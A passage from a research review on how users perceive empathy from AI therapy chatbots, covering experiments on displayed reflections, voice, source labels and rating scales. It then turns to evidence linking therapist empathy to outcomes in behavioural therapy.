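- 15 told the patient that such a reaction was normal.
- 12 said that they understood.
- 13 used some other strategy.

The module picks strategies at random, weighted by how often clinicians used them. It picks one strategy if the classifier has found a single type and two if the classifier has found more. If it picks the reassurance and the question about the programme, it copies the definitions of both into the instructions that GPT-4o receives before writing its reply. GPT-4o might then write, "It's completely normal to have nothing left after a day like that. Shall we look at the plan together and see whether ten minutes would be easier?"

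In this reply, the agent claims no feelings and gives Hanna something to answer. The clinicians most often answered messages like hers with a practical question, which an outside reader might not label as empathy. Most of their praise went to patients who implied that they were doing well, and 49 of the 72 responses to such messages included praise.

The method's obvious weakness is that the counts record what clinicians did, not whether patients felt understood. The clinicians were also answering single sentences, without a continuing conversation to draw on. Because the choice is random, Hanna has a fair chance of being praised for a day she spent in bed, unless GPT-4o words the praise carefully. In a six-week trial of the coach, many participants noticed no difference in empathy between the version with this module and the others, one of which was instructed not to show empathy.

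### Displayed thoughts, conversational style and voice

Other researchers have changed what the user sees alongside the reply, rather than the reply itself. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025), 188 people chatted with a bot for five to ten minutes about a difficult situation with another person. Half of them saw a few words, such as "That makes me sad", in a separate field just before each reply. The model wrote these inner reflections in both groups, so the only difference was whether people could see them.

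Median perceived empathy was 64.5 out of 100 without the reflections and 74.0 with them. The statistical effect was small (r = 0.17) because ratings varied widely within each group. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the reflections would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The reflections did not significantly change the number or length of the messages people sent.

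The ratings came from the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS), on which users rate their agreement with ten statements. One of these is "The system expressed emotions" (full wording in Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*). A bot that displays "That makes me sad" will score higher on that statement almost by definition. However, the median for the four statements about understanding and trust, which don't mention emotions, also rose, from 67.1 to 73.8, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

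"That makes me sad" is also close to what Concannon and Tomalin would call a credibility fallacy, but it raised the average rating. Perhaps people forgive an agent more easily for claiming a feeling than for claiming a sleepless night. Nobody asked the participants what they thought the reflections were.

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot showed its "thinking" for five seconds before giving advice on a habit or an upsetting situation. Some participants saw supportive intentions, such as aiming to validate the user's feelings. Others saw a promise of expert, evidence-based guidance, and a third group saw no thinking. None of the text claimed that the bot had feelings, and the bot wrote its advice from the same kind of prompt in every case. Participants saw the bot with the supportive thinking as warm, empathic and caring, and the one that showed no thinking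 as unengaging and less warm. Stating good intentions was enough to make the bot seem kinder, even though its advice was brief and practical.

An agent's conversational style can also carry relational cues. Li and colleagues describe a study by Chauvin and colleagues in which older French adults talked about exercise with a virtual agent. All versions of the agent used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that relies on reflective listening to bring out a person's own reasons for change. Participants found the agent more empathetic when it let them lead the conversation than when it steered. This matches the *SENSE-7* participant who disliked having a solution pushed. Li and colleagues also mention an agent for people who drink too much. It showed empathy through its words and face, and users found it more human-like.

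Remembering what the user said is also a relational cue, but it may make users feel more judged. In earlier work that Cox and colleagues cite, people felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them. Hanna might like the agent to recall that mornings are hard for her but prefer it to forget how many walks she has skipped.

Voice has given weaker results. Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, in *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes*, made nine recordings of synthetic female voices answering a caller to a mental health helpline. They adjusted the voices to convey low, medium or high empathy, and 306 psychology students rated three recordings each. The students rated the high-empathy voices 0.8 points above the low ones on a ten-point scale, but could not reliably tell the medium voices from either.

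Differences between listeners accounted for 46% to 63% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the scale, while differences between voices accounted for 1.5% to 2.5%. Some listeners give high marks to everything, and the calculation counts this as a difference between listeners, so the result doesn't mean that people heard completely different things. The students were also overhearing someone else's call, so the experiment measured the judgement of an audience rather than a caller.

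### Differences between users

In the inner-reflections study, who the users were and what they talked about mattered about as much as whether they saw the reflections. The median rating was 13% higher among women than among men. It was 16% higher among people who often used mental health apps, and also among people who had chosen an emotionally challenging topic. The reflections helped all these groups to a similar degree. People who had experienced depression or anxiety rated the bot much like those who had not, which is mildly encouraging for therapy agents, but Schmidmaier and colleagues had excluded anyone with an uncontrolled mental health condition that seriously affected daily life.

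The difference between men and women may not be general. *SENSE-7* found none, and in the voice experiment women gave higher ratings on only one of the two scales, where the difference barely reached significance. Age had no clear effect on overall ratings in *SENSE-7*, though a poor reply lowered the ratings of people aged 36 to 45 more than those of others. People who trusted AI more gave higher ratings.

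*SENSE-7* also reports that people who manage their emotions by rethinking the situation wanted less empathy with personal and work problems. Its coefficients imply a tiny difference, about 0.05 points on a three-point scale for each point on the coping questionnaire, so adapting an agent to this trait would make little difference.

Cultural background may make more difference. In the voice experiment, students of Asian background gave ratings 6.5 points higher on the longer scale than students from Australia, New Zealand and the rest of Oceania. The high-empathy voices were rated only 3.9 points higher than the low-empathy ones.

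Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues compared ratings from 400 Chinese and English speakers. The two groups gave similar ratings to a system's empathic behaviour, but the Chinese speakers rated non-empathic behaviour substantially higher. An experiment that compares a warm agent with a neutral one could therefore find a smaller effect in China than in an English-speaking country, even if people in both places liked the warm agent equally well.

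### What the rating scales miss

In PETS, users rate the agent themselves, which suits a claim about perceived empathy, but the scale covers more than empathy. Users also rate whether they trusted the system and whether it understood their goals and helped them cope. An agent that gave Hanna a sensible plan in a cold tone could score well on several of these statements. She fills in the scale once, after the conversation, so her ratings can't be traced to particular replies.

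Users rate each reply in the *SENSE-7* method, so it can identify the replies they found empathetic, but few people would make this effort outside a paid study. Users' ratings of whole conversations on the method's seven dimensions moved together closely (Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when items always agree, was 0.94). Among replies rated on all seven, only 8% got a poor mark on one dimension and a good mark on another. Users can rank the dimensions by importance when asked, but their ratings mostly reflect one general impression.

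In Concannon and Tomalin's Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication, an outside observer reads the whole conversation and scores ten items from 1 to 7, including warmth, concern, understanding of feelings and responsiveness. They adapted it from a scale that observers use to rate therapists, dropping tone of voice and body language and adding an item for avoiding credibility fallacies. They argue that no two users have the same conversation, because a chatbot rarely gives the same reply twice, but any number of observers can score the same transcript.

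The scale's developers call the result perceived empathy because an observer perceives it, but if the user's own report is the standard, it is expressed empathy. The scale leaves out the user's own rating, although the developers agree that her view is important. One item concerns whether the system seems attuned to the user's "inner world", which an observer can only guess at. When they published the scale, they had not yet validated it or established how well different observers would agree. The 0.274 from the crowd workers suggests that agreement could be a problem.

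Some developers have avoided questionnaires. The makers of XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese social chatbot, treated the number of turns in a conversation as a sign of the chatbot's empathy. Concannon and Tomalin object that someone can play a computer game all day without the game being empathetic. They also criticise automatic scores that compare a chatbot's reply with one written by a person. Such scores reward shared wording, so a kind reply in different words can do badly.

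All ten PETS statements refer to "the system", so a user who believes a person is writing to her could not sensibly answer them. This makes PETS hard to use for comparing an agent with a human therapist.

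## What changes when users know the empathy comes from a machine

Most researchers who compare AI replies with human ones hide the author from their raters, who usually find the AI more empathic. But people tend to rate the same words lower when they believe a machine wrote them. These findings are compatible because a rating can depend on both the wording and the source label, which is what people read or believe about who wrote the reply. A therapy agent has both the machine's wording and its label, so its designers need to know how large each effect is.

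### Ratings without a label

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *British Medical Bulletin*, covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. They compared the empathy of language models with that of health professionals, mostly in written answers to real patients' questions. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher in 13 of the studies, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two.

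The studies used different rating scales, so averaging the raw points would make no sense. Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings. Across the 13 studies with usable figures, the difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.20. If you picked one ChatGPT reply and one professional's reply at random, ChatGPT's would have the higher rating about 73% of the time. (These are not quite the 13 studies that favoured AI. The pool includes one of the dermatology studies and leaves out an oncology study that the chatbots won.)

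The results behind this average vary widely, from −0.99, where dermatologists beat GPT-3.5, to 2.08, where GPT-4 beat patient relations officers at answering complaints. Chance explains almost none of this variation (I² = 97%). GPT-3.5's pooled advantage was 0.51, with an interval that included zero, and GPT-4's was 1.03. The only study that used a validated empathy scale found a difference of just 0.15.

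None of the raters had asked the questions. Some stood in for patients, and others were clinicians, students or lay people. They judged only text, so the comparison left out the professionals' voices and faces. The professionals replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two studies. Length may also have helped the chatbots, since ChatGPT's full answers about breast reconstruction were rated above those of the surgical staff, but its brief ones were not. The comparison closest to therapy was between GPT-4 and licensed mental health professionals who had answered questions on social media. GPT-4 had an advantage of 0.97, but the raters were one psychology undergraduate and one intern. OpenAI has since replaced all these models, so the size of the advantage may be different now.

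Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed the literature beyond medicine in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), and supported their review with *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. All 19 effect sizes in the meta-analysis favoured AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54. By the same calculation as before, the AI reply would be rated higher about 65% of the time. Ong and colleagues also conclude that people find a text less empathic when they think AI wrote it.

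Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, think that language models do well because they have learned a formula people like. They analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones for ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. AI replies typically restate what the person said, tell them their feelings make sense, and then give advice and information. In their first study, a short pattern for this sequence matched about 90% of the replies from each of three models, but only 61% of the human replies. The models asked questions in only 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, and never claimed an experience of their own.

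The psychologist Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares this to the wisdom of the crowd. The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, and a model that has learned from many consoling messages likewise leaves out the clumsy parts. This helps explain the high ratings, but it also raises a doubt about therapy agents, because most raters read the formula once or a few times, whereas Hanna would get it at every check-in.

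### The same words under another name

To separate the wording from the label, researchers have to vary both. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of their 1,454 participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5. Some participants had correct information about the author and others had false information. The average empathy ratings were:

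| Actual author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's wording raised ratings by about one point, and the physician label raised them by about 0.3. Ruben and colleagues report these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, which was 0.60 for the actual author and 0.17 for the label. Both shares look very large partly because the analysis seems to have used an average rating for each question, which removes the disagreement between individual raters. The differences in points are easier to interpret.

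The right-hand column matters most for therapy agents. Participants who thought a chatbot had written the answer still rated ChatGPT's text almost a point above the physician's. The chatbot label lowered the ratings of both texts by a similar amount, and the interaction between label and author was close to zero (0.007). So people still responded to better wording when they believed, rightly or wrongly, that a machine had written it. With truthful labels on both texts, ChatGPT kept its lead, at 3.30 against 2.58. Trust followed the same pattern, with the chatbot label lowering each text's score by 0.36 points.

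The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and independent coders found their answers much more rushed than ChatGPT's. A doctor writing to her own patient might do better. Ruben and colleagues also excluded anyone who misremembered the supposed author, which left 978 participants who believed a physician had written the answers and only 476 who believed a chatbot had. Unless the researchers assigned people unevenly, they must have excluded many of those told it was a chatbot, and the rest may not be typical.

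*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) also varied both author and label, and found a weaker label effect. In the first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice from GPT-4 and from human writers. GPT-4's advice scored higher on cognitive empathy (d = 0.50), and the labels made no significant difference. But 288 of the 931 original participants had failed to recall their instructions, including what they had read about the author.

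In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21. Participants rated emotional empathy by whether the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations", which is hard to believe of a robot. The label's effect on ratings of cognitive empathy was not significant at the researchers' strict threshold. The researchers had chosen the advice that earlier readers found most human, so the AI label may have been less convincing or less off-putting than usual.

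Participants in both studies judged replies to somebody else's problem. In Rubin, Li and colleagues' *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), participants described emotional situations of their own. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote the replies, and participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. A student's plan to repeat the first study, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the original label effect as d = 0.34. According to Festor and colleagues, the AI label mainly lowered ratings of emotional sharing and motivation to help. Ruben and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but an AI label made them feel less heard.

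People seeking help from a support service reacted the same way. National Elf Service's *Conversational agents for mental health apps* describes a 2018 experiment by Morris and colleagues on Koko, a peer-support platform. All 1,284 users received replies written by other users, but a third were told that a robot had written them. That third rated 51% of the replies as good, compared with 60.6% among the other users. The robot introduced itself with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning", so some of the difference may be a reaction to this apology rather than to the robot label.

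In these experiments the label lowered ratings without cancelling the advantage of good wording, but sometimes it does cancel it. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*, reports an experiment by Pareek and Jain. They showed 84 clinical psychology trainees excerpts from three real therapy transcripts and three written by a customised version of ChatGPT. Without labels, the trainees rated the AI's excerpts higher for empathy. When the researchers swapped the labels, the trainees preferred whichever excerpts they believed were human, and when they learned the true sources, they preferred the real therapists' excerpts.

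The design of the trainee study probably strengthened the label's effect. The trainees saw human and AI labels side by side, whereas Ruben's participants read a single answer. The trainees were also preparing to join the profession that the machine was imitating. Users of therapy agents are more like Ruben's participants, since they don't normally read a therapist's reply next to the agent's.

### Higher ratings, fewer takers

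A common explanation for the label effect is that human empathy requires effort or sacrifice. A friend who stays on the phone at midnight gives up sleep, which is evidence that they value the friendship. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that human empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment, and that empathy loses this function when it takes little effort or is automated. This would explain why the AI label lowers ratings of feeling and caring more than ratings of understanding.

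In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested whether people choose a human or an AI reply when they know the source. Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI", and read and rated it.

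Over the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. The gap was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from writers whose work had already scored well. Those replies were taken from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), which also found that AI kept its lead when raters knew whether a person or an AI had written each reply.

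In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of them, from the sources they had chosen. They picked a human 58% of the time but again rated the AI's replies slightly higher, by 0.26 points. The comparison is imperfect because each person rated an AI reply to one situation and a human reply to another, and people may have sent the AI the situations that are easier to answer well.

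Participants still chose AI about four times in ten, so the preference for human replies is modest, although Wenger and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. People can also reasonably want something from a reply that a rating of its wording doesn't capture. Someone might think a shop-bought card has the better verse and still prefer the one her brother wrote. Mistaken expectations probably don't fully explain the preference, because participants in the first three studies made 16 or 20 choices and read a reply after each.

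There was less support for the idea that effort explains the preference. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had into theirs. They may have been judging the work visible in the text, or answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, they did not see AI empathy as effortless, and the explanation depends on their doing so.

These experiments made human and AI replies equally easy to get. ScienceBlog reports that Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human response rather than take an immediate one from AI. But many people who use a therapy agent cannot get a human reply or cannot afford one. Wenger suggests in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. That is plausible, but experiments that offer both a human deck and an AI deck cannot test it.

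### An interviewer on tape

Automation can reduce perceived empathy even when people are told they are talking to a live human. In Nyman, Noromies and colleagues' *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025), 75 students had a video interview of 10 to 15 minutes about their wellbeing, which they were told was live. In the first version, a live interviewer could paraphrase and validate what the student said. In the second, the same interviewer was live but had only six set responses. In the third, an operator played recorded clips of that interviewer, choosing them by the same rules as in the second version. The study did not use AI, and the researchers collected the data in 2017 and 2018.

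The students then rated the interviewer's empathy on a scale from 10 to 50. The averages were 38.9 for the freer live interview, 38.5 for the scripted live one and 31.5 for the recordings. Limiting the interviewer to six responses made almost no difference, but replacing the live interviewer with recordings lowered ratings by about one standard deviation. Software that analysed facial expressions also detected much less joy in the students who watched recordings, but their self-reported mood improved as much as everyone else's.

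Unlike a recording, a live interviewer can nod or smile at the right moment even when the words are fixed. That is the most likely reason for the difference, though some students may have suspected they were watching a recording, and the sound was sometimes out of sync with the picture. The result may explain why AI does so well in studies of text. Written replies remove the timing and facial expression that helped the live interviewer but keep the paraphrasing and validation that language models are good at. Giving a therapy agent a face and a voice might therefore reduce its advantage.

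### When the user knows from the start

Hanna's agent is always labelled as a machine. If the label lowers ratings of warm and neutral replies equally, as it did for both texts in Ruben's experiment, better wording should still make her feel better understood than clumsy wording. The experiment doesn't show that warmth was the reason, because ChatGPT's answers were also more structured and informative. The label hardly affects ratings of understanding, but it makes claims to share feelings less believable, which is another reason for the agent to keep its guess about Hanna's exhaustion and drop its apology.

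Ratings are the easiest thing to measure, but the label could also affect what users disclose. Koko's users had already posted about their trouble when they learned that a "robot" was replying. Experiments that show the label only after people have written cannot detect an effect on what they reveal. Hanna knows she is using software before she starts writing. She might not bother to explain her week to a program, or she might tell it things she would hide from a therapist whose opinion of her matters. The veterans who reported more symptoms to an agent than on a checklist show that software need not make people reticent, but that study compared the agent with a form, not a person.

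In a direct test, researchers would tell one group before they write that they are talking to a person and the other that they are talking to a machine, give both groups the same replies, and then measure what they disclose and how often they return. This would mean deceiving people who want help, which is hard to justify with patients. Researchers could at least vary how prominently an agent reminds users that it is software.

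The label may also affect whether people act on advice. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reis and colleagues in which participants were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had helped produce it. Hanna could similarly enjoy the conversation but not take the walk. But stated willingness is a weak predictor of behaviour, and advice to take a short walk requires less trust than medical advice.

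There is even less evidence on continued use. Many of the 23 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed were short-term, according to the summary in APS Observer's *Teaching*. Wenger and colleagues cite some evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it, so the penalty might fade as Hanna gets used to her agent. It might also grow once she notices that its replies follow a formula.

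People who download a therapy agent have already accepted the label, unlike most participants in these experiments. They may resemble the quarter of participants in Wenger's two online samples who chose AI most of the time. Only 16% and 11% did so in the two student samples. Frequent AI use doesn't seem to set them apart, since Cameron says in the Penn State interview that frequent users were no more willing to choose AI empathy. Attitudes may matter more. In both of Festor's experiments, people with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings, although adjusting for this didn't change the effects of author and label.

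The label penalty is therefore probably smaller among people who sought out an agent than among people recruited to rate replies, but nobody has compared the two groups directly. Patients who get an agent through a health service may differ from both groups, since some may have hoped for a person. Howcroft and colleagues cite the maker of Wysa, a therapy chatbot, as saying that more than 117,000 patients across 31 NHS talking-therapy services have used it.

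## Why empathy matters in behavioural therapy between people

Behavioural therapy works through techniques, so it may seem an odd leading case for the value of empathy. A therapist who treats a fear of dogs has the client approach dogs in small steps. A client who drinks too much writes down every drink and sets a limit. In CBT for depression, client and therapist plan activities like Hanna's walk and examine the thoughts that discourage the client from doing them. Many people have published instructions like these in books.

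Clients in behavioural therapy have to carry out the exercises themselves, mostly alone and between sessions, and many of the exercises are unpleasant. Approaching a dog is frightening for someone with a phobia of dogs, and keeping an honest drinking record can be embarrassing. The therapy works only if the client tells the therapist what is really happening, comes back after a bad week and does the exercises. Even if empathy alone never cured anyone, it could matter a great deal by making clients more willing to do these things.

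### Where feeling understood could help

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a conversation from the fifth session of CBT with an anxious client. He was meant to keep a diary of situations and thoughts, which he called "damned silly stuff". The therapist asked whether he meant the diary or the thoughts in it, acknowledged that it was hard work and took up the joking tone, rather than defending the diary. The client began to talk about how wild he had been before he married, and admitted that he feared an honest look at that side of himself. When the therapist asked whether his wife was reading the diary, he said he had thought of discussing it with her but wasn't sure he should. The conversation would probably not have turned to his wife if the therapist had just reminded him to fill in the diary.

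A therapist can also unknowingly keep a client from exploring a subject. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes Mark, an aspiring actor with severe anxiety, who repeatedly said he suspected that his early relationship with his parents played a part. His therapist did not usually look for causes in the past, and at first she missed these remarks. Mark explored his childhood only once she began to respond to them. His therapy was not behavioural, but a CBT therapist can miss things in the same way.

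Clients who feel understood also seem more likely to return to therapy. Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema (1992), in *Therapeutic empathy and recovery from depression in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, studied 185 patients. Those who stopped early rated their therapists as less empathic, did less of the homework and improved less. Moyers and Miller (2013), in *Is low therapist empathy toxic?*, link low empathy and confrontation in addiction counselling to more drop-out and relapse. In both cases, people may have left because they felt misunderstood, or they may have given poor ratings to a treatment that wasn't helping them.

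The case for the exercises themselves depends more on reasoning. *Efficacy of an Online Self-Help Treatment for Comorbid Alcohol Misuse*, the protocol for a trial with young adults, cites data showing that people with little motivation to change engage poorly with treatment and do worse. The researchers therefore combine CBT with motivational interviewing, hoping that better-motivated people will be more ready to do the CBT homework.

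A therapist who responds to a client's reluctance by insisting on the technique can make matters worse. Castonguay (2004) describes how some cognitive therapists responded when a client reacted badly to the therapy. They tried to persuade the client that the therapy's reasoning was sound, or they treated the complaint as a distorted thought to challenge, as their manual told them to. Both responses seemed to worsen the alliance. If Hanna wrote that walks were pointless, an agent that followed the same manual strictly might correct her thinking when she was really telling it that she was about to give up.

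### Rogers, Beck and Miller

In his 1957 article *The necessary and sufficient conditions of therapeutic personality change*, Carl Rogers argued that the therapist's part in meeting these conditions was to offer empathy, positive regard and congruence, which means being genuine. Rogers also expected clients' perceptions of these qualities to predict whether therapy worked, so his theory was about perceived empathy from the start. If the conditions are sufficient, therapy can work without behavioural exercises.

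Aaron Beck, who founded cognitive therapy, gave empathy a smaller role. In their 1979 treatment manual, he and his colleagues held that warmth and accurate empathy are necessary but not sufficient. These qualities help the client to collaborate, and the techniques then produce much of the improvement. Rogers and Beck therefore disagree about whether an empathic listener is enough without techniques, but both would expect techniques without empathy to disappoint. The assumption that empathy is "crucial" for therapy agents rests on this shared expectation. Self-help books can be used to test it, because they provide the techniques without a listener.

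Empathy has a more specific role in motivational interviewing. The psychologist William Miller developed this method in the 1980s, when many addiction counsellors confronted their clients. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) divides it into a relational component, which centres on empathy, and a technical one, which consists of drawing out "change talk", the client's own arguments for changing. When a client argues against change, the counsellor reflects the argument back with understanding, because arguing would lead the client to defend the habit. If Hanna said that walks were pointless, the counsellor might say, "You don't want to spend the little energy you have on something that won't help," and then ask what she misses about going out.

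Experiments support motivational interviewing, though unevenly. In three trials, researchers randomly chose which people entering treatment for alcohol or drug problems would first have one session of it. Twice as many people who had the session as people who didn't were completely abstinent three to six months later, and in one of the trials they were also more likely to stay in treatment. But in some larger trials the method worked at only some clinics, and several trials found no benefit.

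It is also unclear why the method works. Counsellors who use it hear more change talk, but in two early analyses the amount did not predict whether clients changed. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then rated how strongly clients committed themselves, and found that growing commitment over the session predicted abstinence. Because the method combines empathy with eliciting change talk, we can't tell from its successes what empathy contributes on its own.

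### How closely empathy and recovery go together

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.33. The clients had an average of 25 sessions, according to the website Mad in America.

Among 200 clients, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59 of the 100 whose therapists scored higher on empathy will end up in the better half for outcome, compared with about 41 of the 100 whose therapists scored lower. This assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped. If empathy were unrelated to outcome, both figures would be 50. Empathy accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome (0.28 squared), and the other 92% comes from everything else, including measurement error.

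The results varied considerably between studies, partly because researchers measured empathy in different ways. Mad in America reports that clients' own ratings predicted outcome best. In their 2011 analysis, which covered 59 samples, Elliott and colleagues give a figure for each kind of measure:

| Who or what supplies the measure | Sets of results | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The client rates how well the therapist understood | 38 | 0.32 |
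| An observer rates the therapist from recordings | 27 | 0.25 |
| The therapist rates himself or herself | 11 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy: how closely the therapist's guesses match the client's own answers | 5 | 0.08 |

The differences between the top three rows could be due to chance. The bottom row is lower than the top one by more than chance would explain, though it rests on only five sets of results. Therapists who could predict their clients' questionnaire answers were not noticeably more helpful. Clients' ratings may have the highest correlation because feeling understood is what helps. But clients often rate both the empathy and the outcome, so generous raters could inflate the correlation. The observers' 0.25 is less open to this problem.

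These analyses support the idea that empathy matters in behavioural therapy, but not that it matters more there than in other therapies. A 2002 analysis by the same group found hints that empathy mattered more in cognitive-behavioural therapies, but the 2011 analysis found little sign of this, and in 2018 the correlation generally held across schools of therapy. The correlation was somewhat stronger for less experienced therapists. Perhaps experienced therapists have other ways of rescuing a session, or perhaps so few of them lack empathy that its effect is hard to see.

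The working alliance between client and therapist correlates with outcome about as strongly as empathy does. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. The 8% of variance in outcome that alliance explains can't be added to the 8% that empathy explains, because the questionnaires overlap. A typical alliance statement is "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". Elliott and colleagues mention an older review in which clients' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.62 with their ratings of the therapist's genuineness. Clients seem to form one overall impression, as the users in *SENSE-7* did.

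For therapy over the internet, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome across 23 studies. This appears to contradict Nyman and colleagues, who write that the alliance rarely predicts outcome in internet-based programmes. Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. A study with 50 clients would fail to detect a correlation of 0.275 about half the time, so many studies of that size would find no significant link even if the modest pooled correlation is accurate.

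Clients' sense of being understood is associated with recovery, but a later update found no such link for how often therapists express understanding. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott (2023) examined the sentences in which therapists reflect back what the client has said. Across 43 samples, these reflections had virtually no relation to how well therapy worked. Elliott distinguishes them from therapist empathy as a whole and concludes that whether they help depends on their timing, delivery and adjustment to the client. This complicates attempts to build empathy into software.

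### Nine counsellors and a self-help book

The most striking result comes from a 1980 study of drinkers by Miller, Taylor and West. Miller had trained nine counsellors in empathic listening and in behavioural self-control training, which teaches people to set limits and monitor their drinking. Three supervisors watched them deliver the behavioural treatment and independently ranked them by how much empathy they showed. Clients of the more empathic counsellors tended to drink less afterwards, and the correlation between the rankings and clients' drinking was 0.82 at six months, 0.71 at one year and 0.51 at two years. Differences between counsellors mattered far more than differences between versions of the treatment.

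These figures are much higher than the 0.28 from the meta-analysis, but they come from only nine counsellors. If each counsellor counts as one data point, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.34 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be much closer to 0.28. Unlike in most studies in the meta-analysis, the researchers assigned clients to counsellors at random, so the empathic counsellors did not simply attract easier clients.

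The trial also included people who were given a self-help book to follow at home. According to William R. Miller's *Featured Research*, a summary on his website, 60% of them had a successful outcome, and the counsellors' clients did no better on average. But the counsellors' success rates ranged from 25% to 100%. Five of the nine did better than the book, one did equally well, and three did worse. Miller writes that the clients of those three would apparently have been better off with a good self-help book at home.

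Most readers succeeded with the techniques and no listener, which counts against Beck's expectation that techniques need empathy. The result suggests that a person who delivers the techniques without empathy can do harm, and that an empathic one can do better than the book. A book doesn't contradict its reader or make her feel judged, and she can skip a clumsy paragraph. These clients had also referred themselves for treatment, so many were probably ready to change. Less motivated people might not read the book.

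### Does recovery come first?

Feeling understood could be a result of recovery rather than a cause of it, as with Hanna's ratings of her agent. Elliott and colleagues also cite early studies in which therapists showed more empathy towards brighter and less disturbed clients, who might have recovered faster anyway.

Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema tried to separate the two directions. Their patients had 12 weeks of therapy and rated the therapist on ten statements. According to NFKT's *Empati skala for terapeut* (2017), a Norwegian translation of the scale, the client fills it in after a session. Points for the last five statements are subtracted, so scores run from −15 to +15. The translation adds that therapists often don't know how differently their clients see them.

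The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of equations that estimates several influences at once. Empathy had a moderate-to-large effect on recovery from depression, while depression had quite a small effect on the empathy ratings. Homework had a separate, additional effect. If empathy worked only by getting people to do their homework, the model should have shown little effect of empathy itself.

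This is the best evidence in behavioural therapy that the ratings aren't merely a by-product of recovery. But to separate the effect of perceived empathy on depression from the effect of depression on the ratings, the model has to assume that some other variables affect only the ratings or only the depression. If those variables affect both, its estimates are wrong. A simpler finding that doesn't depend on the model is that patients who also had borderline personality disorder improved less than the others but rated their therapists as just as empathic. If ratings simply followed recovery, theirs should have been lower. The finding also means that feeling as well understood as the others wasn't enough for these patients to recover as much.

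Randomly assigning clients to more and less empathic therapists would show which way the influence runs. Elliott and colleagues consider such an experiment impractical and unethical, because professional codes require every therapist to be caring. A meta-analysis of 82 correlations is not an adequate substitute, though they note that many researchers accept meta-analyses as one. Pooling the correlations makes the average more precise, but it can't show the direction of influence if none of the individual studies can.

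Miller, Benefield and Tonigan came close to such an experiment in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counselling style, a client-centred style or a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles, which rules out differences in training or talent. Clients counselled in the client-centred style voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance, so the style changed what people said during the sessions.

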